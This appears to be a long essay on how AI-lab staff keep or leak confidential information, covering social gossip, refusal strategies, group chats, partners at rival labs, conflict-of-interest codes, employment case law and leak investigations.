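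In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), an interviewer asks the podcaster Shawn Wang how unpublished work gets out of the labs, and he answers, "honestly, just San Francisco parties". Wang also says that people take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and nobody has measured the two effects separately. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret for ten months, although its staff presumably went to parties during that time.

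In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, said he expected no company to have technology that the others lacked, mainly because employees change jobs.

### Common habits and how they fail

The simplest habit is to refuse to discuss a whole topic, by saying "I don't talk about training," for example. This fails if the topic is too narrow or if the speaker starts doing it only once they have something to hide. The calculation below shows why.

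Some people say only what they could back up with a published source. Their choice of source can still give something away, as with the Conjecture engineer who liked the Toronto paper. They also have to remember where they learned each fact. Raemon opens *Can you keep this confidential?* by admitting to sometimes voicing a thought before remembering that it was private. Raemon also describes people who keep separate mental pictures of what is public and what is private, and speak from only one of them. Raemon knew at least two people who could do this but hadn't managed it. A researcher who sits through internal meetings every week may not know whether a number came from a blog post or a slide.

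People are also bad at remembering whom they have told. For *Destination Memory* (2009), Nigel Gopie and Colin MacLeod had students exchange facts with pictures of famous faces. The students were worse at recalling which face they had told a fact than which face had "told" them one. A lab employee who reports a slip a week later may name the wrong listener.

Former employees sometimes say where their information comes from. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), Aschenbrenner repeated an unflattering story about OpenAI's leaders. He added that he had heard it from multiple people, that it didn't come from his time at the company and that he hadn't seen the memo it involved. This is fairer to listeners than letting them assume he had inside knowledge, but they may still think the story is true because he repeated it.

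Another habit is to ask for confidentiality before speaking. *The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"* says everyone knows that the expected answer is "yes", whatever the person's actual policy. Raemon points out that the promise can mean different things. The listener may intend only to avoid raising the subject, to give no hint that a secret exists, or to tell anyone except one particular person. By default, Raemon offers to "try a little bit" to keep the secret from spreading to the point where each person who hears it passes it on to one or more others on average, and treats anything stricter as a favour.

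R₀, a term from epidemiology, here means the average number of new people that each person who hears a secret tells. If R₀ stays constant and below one, a secret told to one friend reaches an average of 1/(1 − R₀) people, including the friend. That is two people if R₀ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. In San Francisco, those ten could easily include someone at a rival lab, so a secret can reach a competitor even if the friend keeps Raemon's default promise.

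Putting a time limit on a secret helps. Ben Pace, who took part in the same discussion, was much more willing to keep a secret for three months than for four years. Three months is long enough to cover most launch dates.

A friend's promise to keep a secret doesn't replace the employer's permission to share it. By asking for the promise, the speaker shows that they knew the information was confidential. The friend then knows it too, and that knowledge would count against both of them in a trade secret case.

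Some gatherings have a rule against attributing remarks. The best known, the Chatham House Rule, comes from a think tank in London. It lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else was there. The invitation to Luma's *Top AI Researchers Roundtable & BBQ Party at a $50M Mansion* promised a discussion in this style, with no media or public recordings. It also promised "cross-organization insight exchange" and a trusted setting for sensitive ideas. One sponsor was a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

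The Chatham House Rule protects the speaker from being quoted by name but does almost nothing to protect the speaker's employer. A researcher from a rival lab who hears about a training method at the barbecue can try it at work without breaking the rule. The invitation shows only what the organisers advertised, and the guests may not have discussed anything sensitive.

Anonymity is also weak in a small group. If only one guest works on a subject, the others will know who made a remark about it. Luma's *engineering serendipity* lists an event for 30 researchers in San Francisco, with two DeepMind scientists among the hosts. Earlier events in the series drew people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Apple. Guests also write things down. Liu (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party*, published recollections of the conversation at a San Francisco dinner and left some lines unattributed. Anyone who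 knows who was there can try to work out who said them.

All these habits take attention, and alcohol reduces it. For *Alcohol and Group Formation* (2012), Michael Sayette and colleagues put 720 social drinkers into groups of three strangers and gave some of the groups vodka and cranberry juice. The drinkers felt closer to each other than people in the other groups did, and all three members of a drinking group were more likely to join in the conversation. A security officer would worry about strangers quickly feeling like friends, though the experiment didn't test whether the drinkers gave away secrets.

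### Why a refusal can give away the answer

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab uses method M, and asks someone who works there. The employee refuses to answer 90% of the time when the lab uses M and 30% of the time when it doesn't.

In 1,000 such conversations, the claim would be true in 300, and the employee would refuse in 270 of those. It would be false in the other 700, and the employee would refuse in 210 of those. The claim is true in 270 of the 480 refusals, so a listener who knows the employee's habits should raise the estimated probability that it is true from 30% to 56%.

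| Refuses when true | Refuses when false | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 30% | 56% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% |

If an employee always refuses to answer, the estimate stays at 30%. Someone who refuses 60% of the time, whatever the truth, gives nothing away by refusing but still answers the question in the other 40% of conversations.

"I can neither confirm nor deny that" is called a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA later refused to say whether it had records about the ship. Even these replies can reveal a lot about the agencies that give them, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The best of the government's "we cannot confirm nor deny" claims*.

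*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), written by someone who tries to live by this practice, recommends always refusing a question if one of its possible answers would be worth hiding, whether or not that answer is true. People should start before they have a secret, because if someone says "no" for years and then says "I can't confirm or deny that", the listener learns that something has changed. Similarly, a lab researcher who chats about training until March and then goes quiet reveals that something changed around then.

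The rule is impossible to follow completely. As the *FAQ* notes, even "What did you do today?" could have an answer worth hiding, such as "I stole your car". The *FAQ* therefore suggests refusing at random some of the time. Someone with something to hide on 1% of days could refuse to answer on 2% of days, or on 10% to be safer. But at 2%, they have something to hide in half of the cases where they refuse, so each refusal raises a listener's estimate of that chance from 1% to 50%. At 10%, a refusal still raises it to 10%.

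*Meta-Honesty*, an essay on how honest people should handle awkward questions, argues that consistently refusing to answer can't work even in principle, because a person could have had too many different things to hide. *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* defends the idea, though it grants that someone who rarely refuses makes it obvious, by refusing, that they have something to hide. Lab employees have an easier task than either essay considers, because they can limit their refusals to a few subjects and don't have to hide what they do outside work.

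### How small hints add up

A listener can also combine hints from several people. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has delayed its next model. One employee laughs when the subject comes up, another suddenly has time for a holiday, and a third says the autumn "should be quieter than we thought". Suppose each hint is twice as likely if the model is late as it would be if the model were on time, and that once you know whether the model is late, one hint doesn't make another more or less likely.

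A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each hint doubles the first number:

- After one hint the odds are 2 to 4, or 33%.
- After two they are 4 to 4, or 50%.
- After three they are 8 to 4, or 67%.

Each of the three employees revealed little and could not know what the others had said. Two more hints of the same strength would take the estimate to 89%.

The calculation fails if the hints share a source. If three people heard the same story from one engineer, they provide only one hint, and the estimate should stop at 33%. This mistake is easy to make at a conference, where a visitor who hears the same ranking of labs at five receptions may be hearing a single rumour. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, said talk at NeurIPS 2025 about which labs were ahead felt like "an export out of SF gossip", according to Sources' *Google’s rise, RL mania, and a party boat*.

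### A workable rule and its price

Staff can decide beforehand which topics they won't discuss, because they can't work out over dinner how much each answer would reveal. They can then refuse whether a rumour is true, false or ridiculous. The topics have to be broad, because "I don't discuss method M" is already a hint, while anyone at any lab could say "I don't discuss how we train models". Colleagues should use roughly the same list, or a listener can learn something by comparing those who refuse with those who answer.

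People will still let things slip. The *FAQ*'s 2024 addendum gives a first-person account of telling the truth in the heat of the moment. Its plan for next time is to say "Oops, I should have been Glomarizing earlier" and then stop. This prevents further disclosures but tells the listener that the last one was important. Conjecture's advice to avoid drawing attention to a slip seems better for a dinner party, at least if the listener lets the conversation move on.

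Confidentiality makes socialising much harder because AI is what these people most want to talk about. Someone who won't discuss training, unreleased models or schedules may have little to contribute for much of the evening. They can't deny a false rumour about their own lab, even one that hurts a colleague. Pace disliked listening to people talk around something he already knew because they couldn't reveal that they knew it too. Another participant in Raemon's discussion, jacobjacob, said that a person with 10 or 100 small secrets has to check every sentence against all of them, and eventually can't converse or think clearly. A short list of topics to avoid is much easier to remember than a hundred separate facts.

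Outsiders would also lose information if staff strictly followed the rules, including some of what Buck now hears from friends. Buck expects this gossip might dry up anyway if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, which is when outsiders would need the information most. A lab could reduce the loss by telling staff which safety results they are free to discuss.

### Shared houses

The New York Times identified at least ten group houses for AI and technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026). Startup founders and engineers use them to make contacts, and some residents pay up to $10,000 a month for a room.

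Refusing to answer questions protects confidential information less well in a shared house, because housemates can learn things without asking. They can see that someone has come home at three in the morning for two weeks and then slept until noon, and they can hear phone calls through the wall. Each observation is only a weak hint, but over months housemates can compare many of them with what the lab later announces. After two or three launches, they may know what the week before a release looks like.

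Residents may not know who is listening. Police in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, have logged 37 incidents at one of the houses, AGI House, since 2022, and at least 17 involved complaints about large parties and events. Taking calls elsewhere and locking screens will prevent the most obvious accidents. One commenter on Raemon's post warns friends about a three-year-old who can read and sometimes asks, in front of everyone in the living room, what a phrase on the commenter's screen means.

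### Group chats

A group chat keeps a written record, even though it can feel like a dinner among the same friends, and its members change jobs. Suppose 20 researchers at various labs start a chat, and each has a 15% chance of changing employer within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%, so the chat's audience can change even if nobody joins or leaves. On some services, such as Slack, a new member of a channel can also read everything written before they joined.

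Members of a group chat often don't check who else is in it. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic, Jeffrey Goldberg, to a chat on the messaging app Signal in which senior officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen, and none of them noticed. A group of engineers can similarly overlook a former colleague who is still in their chat after moving to Meta.

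Forwarding a message is worse than retelling it because a forwarded screenshot shows the exact words, often with the sender's name and the time, while a friend who repeats a remark at dinner will probably be vague about the wording. The screenshot also leaves out context, such as the joke that came before, and may leave out a "please don't share" in the original message.

Signal and several other apps can delete messages automatically after a set time. This limits what a thief can read on a stolen phone and makes a chat more like speech, which leaves no record unless someone makes one. Members can still take screenshots or photograph the screen. Deletion can also hurt a sender accused of leaking, who can no longer produce the message to show that it was harmless.

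Employers may treat the use of disappearing messages as suspicious in itself. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in September 2026 after it discovered that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the three deny wrongdoing. As with refusals, someone who uses a one-week timer in every chat reveals little by using it with colleagues, but turning it on in a single chat just after the company announces a leak investigation gives the investigators a reason to ask why.

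Deleting messages can also break the law. In American civil cases, a party has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses messages because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them, the court may order measures to repair the harm. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable, or decide the case against it.

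Disappearing messages have repeatedly caused problems for technology companies in court. In *Waymo v. Uber*, the judge allowed Waymo to cite Uber's use of them to explain gaps in Waymo's evidence. In 2023 another federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats in an antitrust case. Google had let each employee decide which chats to save, and the rest disappeared after 24 hours. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a ruling without a trial against a rival it accused of stealing trade secrets. The rival had left automatic email deletion running and, after the judge issued an injunction, had moved its staff to an app with disappearing messages.

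A company that expects a lawsuit sends staff a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep anything relevant. The hold can cover personal phones used for work, and anyone who receives one should turn off disappearing-message timers in the affected chats. A friend in the same chat who has no part in the dispute usually doesn't have to keep anything until a subpoena arrives. However, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, commits a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

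## Partners, relatives and friends at rival labs

Couples usually spend more time together than housemates do, and they often share money. A partner at a rival lab can therefore create a conflict of interest, which is a personal tie or financial stake that could pull an employee away from their duty to the employer. The employee might accidentally reveal a secret at home. Loyalty to the partner might also affect decisions at work, such as whether to recruit the partner's best colleague.

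Marriage can give a lab employee a financial stake in a rival. In California, anything either spouse earns during the marriage, including shares, generally belongs to both unless they have agreed otherwise. If a Google researcher's wife earns Anthropic shares, the researcher owns half of them and gains when Anthropic wins a customer from Google. Unmarried partners have no automatic claim on each other's shares, though they may well expect to share the proceeds.

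### What the published codes say

In its code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, Google tells staff with partners or relatives at competitors to use common sense. They must not tell these people anything confidential or "solicit confidential information from them about their company". The passage doesn't require staff to report the relationship, but elsewhere in the code Google asks them to talk to their manager and its ethics team about any situation that might create a conflict of interest or look like one.

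Google also wants anyone who receives a competitor's confidential information to contact Google's lawyers immediately. Suppose a Google researcher's husband works at OpenAI and mentions an unannounced release date. Following the rule would reveal to Google's lawyers that he leaked it, so many people would rather pretend they hadn't heard.

Google's code allows an engineer to date someone at OpenAI, but it bans relationships inside the company in which one person has authority over the other, even as technical lead on a shared project.

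Microsoft's *Trust Code* asks staff to avoid or withdraw from situations where a personal relationship might influence their decisions. It warns that a conflict can exist even if the employee is convinced it won't affect them. Staff have to disclose conflicts and get advice or approval, but Microsoft keeps the detailed policy internal.

Meta (2026) says a conflict may arise when an employee, or sometimes a close family member, has a close personal relationship with a current, former or potential competitor. Staff shouldn't decide for themselves whether they have a conflict. They consult internal guidance, talk to their manager and, if the detailed policy requires it, submit a request through an online tool. The manager reviews the request, sometimes with a specialist team, and the employee must follow the guidance they receive on it.

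Meta's examples of what needs approval include side jobs, investments, board seats and supervising a relative, but not having a partner who works at a rival lab. The public text leaves it unclear whether a Meta researcher has to report a boyfriend at OpenAI. It clearly counts hints to friends or family about launches as leaks, along with accidental disclosures.

Less is known about the rules for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's board issued a new conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Returns to Board After Investigation*, but that alone doesn't show how the company treats an employee's relationship. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares, requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that covers all staff and addresses conflicts of interest, though the code doesn't have to mention partners specifically.

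### Two researchers move in together

Suppose Ana and Ben work at different labs on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a very large amount of text. Both labs have a process like Meta's, and Ana and Ben decide to share an apartment.

Ana should report this before the move. She should name Ben's employer, describe his job as it is publicly known and mention any shares she would benefit from. She should leave out anything he has told her privately. If he has just joined an unannounced project, for example, putting that on the form would reveal his employer's secret to hers. She should update the form if they marry or if either of them changes jobs.

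This kind of form suits a side job, which a company can refuse. Ana's lab can't sensibly refuse her permission to live with Ben, so the reviewers have to decide what she may do at work. Her manager knows which projects she works on, but a central team is more likely to treat similar couples alike. Neither can ask Ben's lab what he does without exposing him to questions there.

The reviewers mainly need to know which secrets Ana has, how easily Ben could use them and how soon they will go out of date. The published codes leave the choice of remedy to the reviewers, who have roughly four options.

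| Response | What changes for Ana | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | She promises not to discuss work, takes calls behind a closed door and locks her screen | Slips and overheard calls |
| Recusal | She stays out of decisions about hiring Ben's colleagues or dealing with his employer | Everything she knows about her own team's methods |
| Reduced access | She loses access to projects her job doesn't require | The secrets of the projects she still works on |
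| Reassignment | She moves to work that Ben's team couldn't use | What she already knows, until it goes out of date |

Recusal means stepping out of decisions, or giving up access to information, because of a conflict of interest. It works well for a purchasing manager whose brother owns a supplier. Ana can leave the room when her team discusses hiring Ben's colleague, but she can't recuse herself from pre-training work without changing jobs.

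Couples also have far more chances to slip than friends do. Suppose Ana has a 0.1% chance of revealing something useful each time she and Ben spend an evening together. Over 300 evenings in a year, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. With a friend she meets once a month, it is about 1% a year. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and a couple with a firm rule against talking about work might have a much lower chance. They also have a strong reason to keep the rule, since both could lose their jobs over a leak.

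Ben could learn things even if Ana kept the rule. In 2024 the SEC accused a Houston man, Tyler Loudon, of making $1.76 million by trading on a takeover he had learned about from his wife's work calls. She was a manager at the oil company BP, and the couple worked at home within 20 feet of each other. Taking the calls behind a closed door would have protected BP better than filling in a disclosure form. According to the SEC, she told her supervisor after Loudon confessed to her. BP found no evidence that she had knowingly leaked anything, but dismissed her anyway.

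Moving Ana to another team would reduce the risk in both directions, because she would stop learning pre-training secrets and have less use for Ben's. If Ben's lab then moved him as well, the couple would suffer a second career setback for little extra protection. The labs can't easily avoid this without discussing their employees' private lives with each other.

Ana's lab could reasonably start by reminding her of the confidentiality rules, keeping her out of decisions about Ben's lab and removing any access she doesn't need. Reassigning her makes sense if she is one of the few people who know something that Ben could easily remember and immediately use, such as the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it.

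### Rulon-Miller v. IBM

Virginia Rulon-Miller joined IBM as a receptionist in 1967 and became a marketing manager in San Francisco, in the division that sold typewriters and other office equipment. In 1976 she met Matt Blum, who also worked for IBM. He left for a competitor, QYX, the following year. When IBM promoted her to manager in 1978, her superiors knew that the two were dating, and her supervisor, Phillip Callahan, told her he had no problem with it.

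In 1979 IBM gave her a $4,000 merit raise. A week later Callahan told her the relationship was a conflict of interest and gave her "a couple of days to a week" to choose between Blum and her management job. The next day he said he was making the decision for her and removed her from management. She took this as a dismissal, but IBM said he had only transferred her. A jury awarded her $100,000 in compensation and $200,000 in punitive damages. A California appeals court upheld the awards in 1984.

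In *Rulon-Miller v. IBM Corp*, the court relied heavily on IBM's privacy policy. Thomas Watson Jr., a former chairman, had told managers that off-duty behaviour concerned the company only if it reduced an employee's ability to do the job, interfered with other people's work or affected IBM's reputation in a major way. Any harm had to be clear "beyond reasonable doubt". Justice Rushing wrote that employees were entitled to the benefit of rules their employer had adopted to protect them.

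IBM also cited a rule against associations with competitors that might interfere with an employee's independent judgement. But the rule came from a policy headed "Gifts" that dealt mostly with outside work and investments. Callahan admitted that IBM didn't require staff to give up friends who had left for competitors. Blum still played on an IBM softball team.

Rushing accepted that IBM could dismiss someone for a conflict of interest, and left it to the jury to decide whether Rulon-Miller's relationship had created one. Her job gave her no sensitive information that could have helped QYX. IBM also argued that the relationship hurt morale, but the two employees who had passed on rumours about the couple didn't think it made her a worse manager. The court concluded that the alleged conflict was a pretext. It upheld the punitive damages because Callahan had acted as if the relationship were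 news to him, offered her a choice and then taken it away.

Ana would have a weaker case because she has information that could help Ben's team, and the trial judge in *Rulon-Miller* told jurors to consider whether the employee held a sensitive or confidential position. Her lab may also never have promised to stay out of its employees' private lives.

### Off-duty conduct and marital status

Later decisions made cases like Rulon-Miller's harder to win. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), California's Supreme Court ruled that an employee whose employer breaks the implied promise of fair dealing can recover only contract damages, which rules out punitive awards for that breach. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), it held that the implied promise can't give employees rights beyond those they and the employer agreed to. Many technology workers sign a statement that they work at will, but an employer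 that publishes a privacy policy like Watson's could still have to honour it.

California's constitution also protects privacy against both private organisations and the government, but courts weigh the intrusion against the organisation's reasons for it. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a lender dismissed its national sales manager, Robert Barbee, over a relationship with a subordinate. An appeals court sided with the company. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup's *Termination Of Supervising Employee For Dating A Subordinate* (2004), the court held that the company's interests outweighed Barbee's, particularly because he had notice of its rule.

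Barbee also relied on a state law that seems to protect any lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. The court held that this law only lets state officials enforce rights that employees already have. A lab that gave its staff clear written notice about partners at competitors would probably cite *Barbee*. The comparison is imperfect because a manager dating a subordinate raises worries about favouritism and harassment that Ana and Ben do not.

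California forbids discrimination based on marital status, so a lab can't treat Ana worse for marrying Ben than it would if they lived together unmarried. But in *Chen v. County of Orange* (2002), an appeals court held that the ban protects people for being married, not for being married to a particular person. Ana's lab could therefore restrict her work because her husband is at a rival. New York's highest court drew the same distinction in 1980, as did a British appeal tribunal in *Hawkins v Atex* (2012). However, a California employer may not treat Ana worse because of Ben's national origin, since state law also forbids discrimination based on the national origin of people an employee associates with.

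### Two directors of OpenAI

The best-documented conflicts of interest at AI labs involve directors. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder he led, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its public account of the grant that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married that August, and Daniela later joined OpenAI.

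Daniela and Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, left OpenAI's board in 2021, reportedly citing the potential conflict created by her new company. He later wrote that he had a financial interest in both companies through her, and that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that in January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife was president, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. By October 2026 she also chaired the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

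Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, joined OpenAI's board in 2020. Musk had left the board in 2018, and OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a potential future conflict as Tesla focused more on AI. In November 2021 Zilis had twins with Musk. The public found out in July 2022, when Business Insider reported that the parents had asked a Texas court to change the twins' names. Zilis stayed on OpenAI's board until March 2023, the month Musk incorporated xAI. In November 2024 she and xAI joined Musk as plaintiffs in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

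In both cases, the tie existed before the rival company did. A rule that covered only existing competitors would not have applied to Zilis's relationship with Musk until her last month on the board. Meta's wording, which includes potential competitors, would have covered it sooner. Google warns staff that a harmless situation can become a conflict when circumstances change.

Directors usually handle conflicts of interest by disclosing them and leaving the room for certain discussions and votes. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Adam D'Angelo did this at OpenAI, according to Sam Altman. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, which had its own chatbot, and had offered to leave OpenAI's board if the other directors thought it necessary. The governance adviser Nell Minow told Meyer that recusal was unlikely to be enough for conflicts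 over AI, because AI affects every part of a company's operations and strategy.

These rules don't transfer directly to staff. Directors owe the company a legal duty of loyalty, and outsiders can identify them and check their ties. Most can also give up their seat without losing their main income. Ana has no public role, and reassignment could take away the work she trained for. She also depends on the manager who reviews her disclosure, whereas a director answers to the rest of the board. Meta's separate *Director Code of Conduct* (2025) allows only a board committee to grant waivers. Any conflict rules the board adopts for directors override the staff rules for anyone who is both an employee and a director, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

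### Claims about spies and seduction

Labs reportedly warn staff about honeypots, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used one to steal an AI lab's secrets. In October 2025 The Times of London reported, relying largely on security consultants and former officials, that Chinese and Russian agents were seducing technology workers in Silicon Valley. One consultant, James Mulvenon, said he had received many LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. Such requests may be attempts at espionage, but they don't show that anyone obtained a secret.

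Court records offer firmer evidence from the military. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, pleaded guilty in 2014 to giving classified information to a Chinese woman he was dating. David Slater, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, pleaded guilty in 2025 to sharing classified information about the war in Ukraine on a dating site with someone who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman. Both men had far stricter training than an AI researcher has, but their cases can't show how often people at AI labs tell secrets to a partner. A lab that responded by investigating everyone with a Chinese partner would overlook Ben and risk breaking discrimination law.

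### What a strict rule would cost

A disclosure rule protects secrets only if people obey it, and harsh consequences discourage them from disclosing. To take invented figures, suppose 50 employees of a lab have partners at rivals. If disclosure usually leads to a reminder, perhaps 90% will come forward, leaving five relationships hidden. If it leads to automatic reassignment and only 40% come forward, the lab moves 20 people and leaves 30 relationships hidden. Employees have a real reason to keep quiet, since BP dismissed a manager who reported her husband. Hidden relationships are also more dangerous than disclosed ones, because anyone who discovers one can blackmail the employee.

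Disclosing a relationship can be intrusive even when the lab takes no action. It may reveal someone's sexual orientation or an affair, and Meta's process begins with a conversation with the person's manager, who also influences their pay and promotion. A lab could instead let staff report to a small conflicts team, which would tell the manager only what needs to change at work. It could also promise that an honest report won't by itself count against anyone.

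Precautions against leaks may affect one partner more than the other. In *Coleman v Skyrail Oceanic* (1981), an English travel agency dismissed a booking clerk after she married a man who worked for a rival agency. The two companies had discussed the risk of leaks and chose to dismiss her rather than her husband because they assumed he was the breadwinner. The Court of Appeal held that this was sex discrimination. Labs that make their decisions separately can produce a similar result without that assumption. If each lab protects its most senior researchers from reassignment, the junior partner will usually be the one reassigned.

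A rule for spouses and live-in partners also misses many people who could do more damage. Ana's closest friend may lead pre-training at a rival, while a colleague's husband works in payroll there. But a lab whose 2,000 researchers each have ten friends at competitors would have to process 20,000 reports to know about them all. For most friendships, it has to rely on the ordinary duty of confidentiality and ask for a report only when someone shares a home or money with a competitor's employee, or has to make a decision that affects a friend there.

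## Leak investigations and the OpenAI dismissals of 2024

A company usually discovers a leak when its information appears somewhere outside the company, such as in a news article. Investigators then know what got out and roughly when, and they work backwards to the people who had it. This method works much better for documents than for conversations, so a researcher who emails a file to a friend is far more likely to be identified than one who describes it at dinner.

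### How a company traces a leak

Investigators usually start with a permission list, which names everyone who could have opened a document, and an access log, which shows which accounts opened it and when. The log is shorter and more useful, but it misses anyone who read the document on a colleague's screen.

The FBI used such records in 2017 to find Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who had sent a secret report to the news site The Intercept. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the site. Those emails were about a podcast, not the leak. Winner later pleaded guilty, but the same evidence could as easily have pointed to an innocent colleague who had emailed the site about the podcast.

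Several leaks narrow the search faster than one, but appearing in every access log doesn't prove guilt, because people open the documents their work requires. Suppose a lab with 2,000 staff suffers three leaks, each from a document that 40 people opened. A team of 12 that worked on all three projects would appear in every log, and the leaker might be any of them or someone they told. The chance that a particular innocent person opened all three documents would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million, only if people opened documents at random.

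Records of people's movements can mislead too. Prosecutors say Linwei Ding, the Google engineer charged with stealing trade secrets, had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to help find leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report in The Information that is based on one person's account. According to that report, security staff feed a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. Ben's Bites' *Source*, a shorter summary of the same report, adds that the tool compares articles with access logs. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Software can search far more messages than a person could,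 but it will also find more innocent matches. If a release date appeared in 60 channels with 900 members between them, the list would do little to identify the leaker.

A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once found a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps allow 1,024 versions, enough to identify one person in a company of a thousand. A journalist who quotes three consecutive sentences reveals only two of the gaps, which leaves 256 possible versions, and one who paraphrases reveals none. Small changes in wording or figures survive quotation better, but staff may then act on a false number. It isn't publicly known whether any frontier lab marks documents this way.

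American employers can generally search the accounts and laptops they provide, especially if they have warned staff. Personal accounts have more protection. California forbids employers from demanding access to employees' personal social media, except for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. European human rights law, which still applies in Britain, also limits searches of work accounts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the engineer because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be.

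In 2006, Hewlett-Packard went much too far in trying to find out which of its directors was talking to the press. Its investigators impersonated directors and journalists to get phone records. The company's chair, Patricia Dunn, resigned, and Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general.

Interviews often come late, when the investigators already have logs and messages to check each answer against. An employee who gives a wrong answer may then also be accused of misleading the investigation, which can be easier to prove than the leak. The lawyer asking the questions represents the company. American lawyers normally explain this at the start, because a worried employee can easily think the lawyer is there to advise them. Staff can refuse to answer, but the company can usually dismiss them for it.

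### From a warning to a prosecution

Companies can choose from a wide range of penalties, and the evidence they need rises with the severity only once a court is involved.

| Sanction | Who decides, and on what evidence | What outsiders can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder or formal warning | A manager or human resources, with no fixed standard | The company objected to something |
| Loss of access or a move to other work | Management or security staff, who may act on suspicion | The company no longer wanted to take the risk |
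| Dismissal | The company, which needs no proof if the employee works at will | The company wanted the person to leave |
| Lawsuit | A judge or jury, who ask whether the claim is more likely true than not | Very little until the court rules |
| Prosecution | A jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt | After a conviction, that the person almost certainly did it |

A warning has little immediate effect on the employee, but it makes the next offence more serious. It also leaves a written record that the company can later use to show the employee knew the rule.

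Companies and prosecutors mostly take legal action over the alleged copying of files rather than casual conversation. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before starting a job at OpenAI. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets.

A company that dismisses someone for leaking has good reasons not to go further. If it sues, it has to describe its secret to a court and hand over internal documents that the former employee's lawyers ask for. If it accuses someone publicly and can't support the claim, it may face a defamation suit. It therefore tends to say little, and outsiders have to rely on the dismissed person's account.

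### Meta's dismissals and the prediction-market bets

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg complained to Meta's staff that everything he said leaked, and someone leaked a recording of his remarks. Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, then warned staff in a memo that the company would take "appropriate action, including termination", against leakers. *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025) reported that the memo was also leaked.

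Four weeks later, on February 27, Meta announced that it had dismissed roughly 20 people, about one in 3,700 of its roughly 74,000 employees, for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to dismiss more. *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025) credits The Verge with the news. A spokesperson told Quartz that leaking was against the rules "no matter the intent". Meta did not reveal what the employees had leaked or who received it, so outsiders can't tell whether they had sent product plans to a rival or a recording of Zuckerberg to a reporter.

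Meta also made its staff meetings less open. Employees could no longer comment in a chat during live presentations or vote on which questions Zuckerberg should answer. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that people sometimes leak to put pressure on management, but that leaking is more likely to have the opposite effect.

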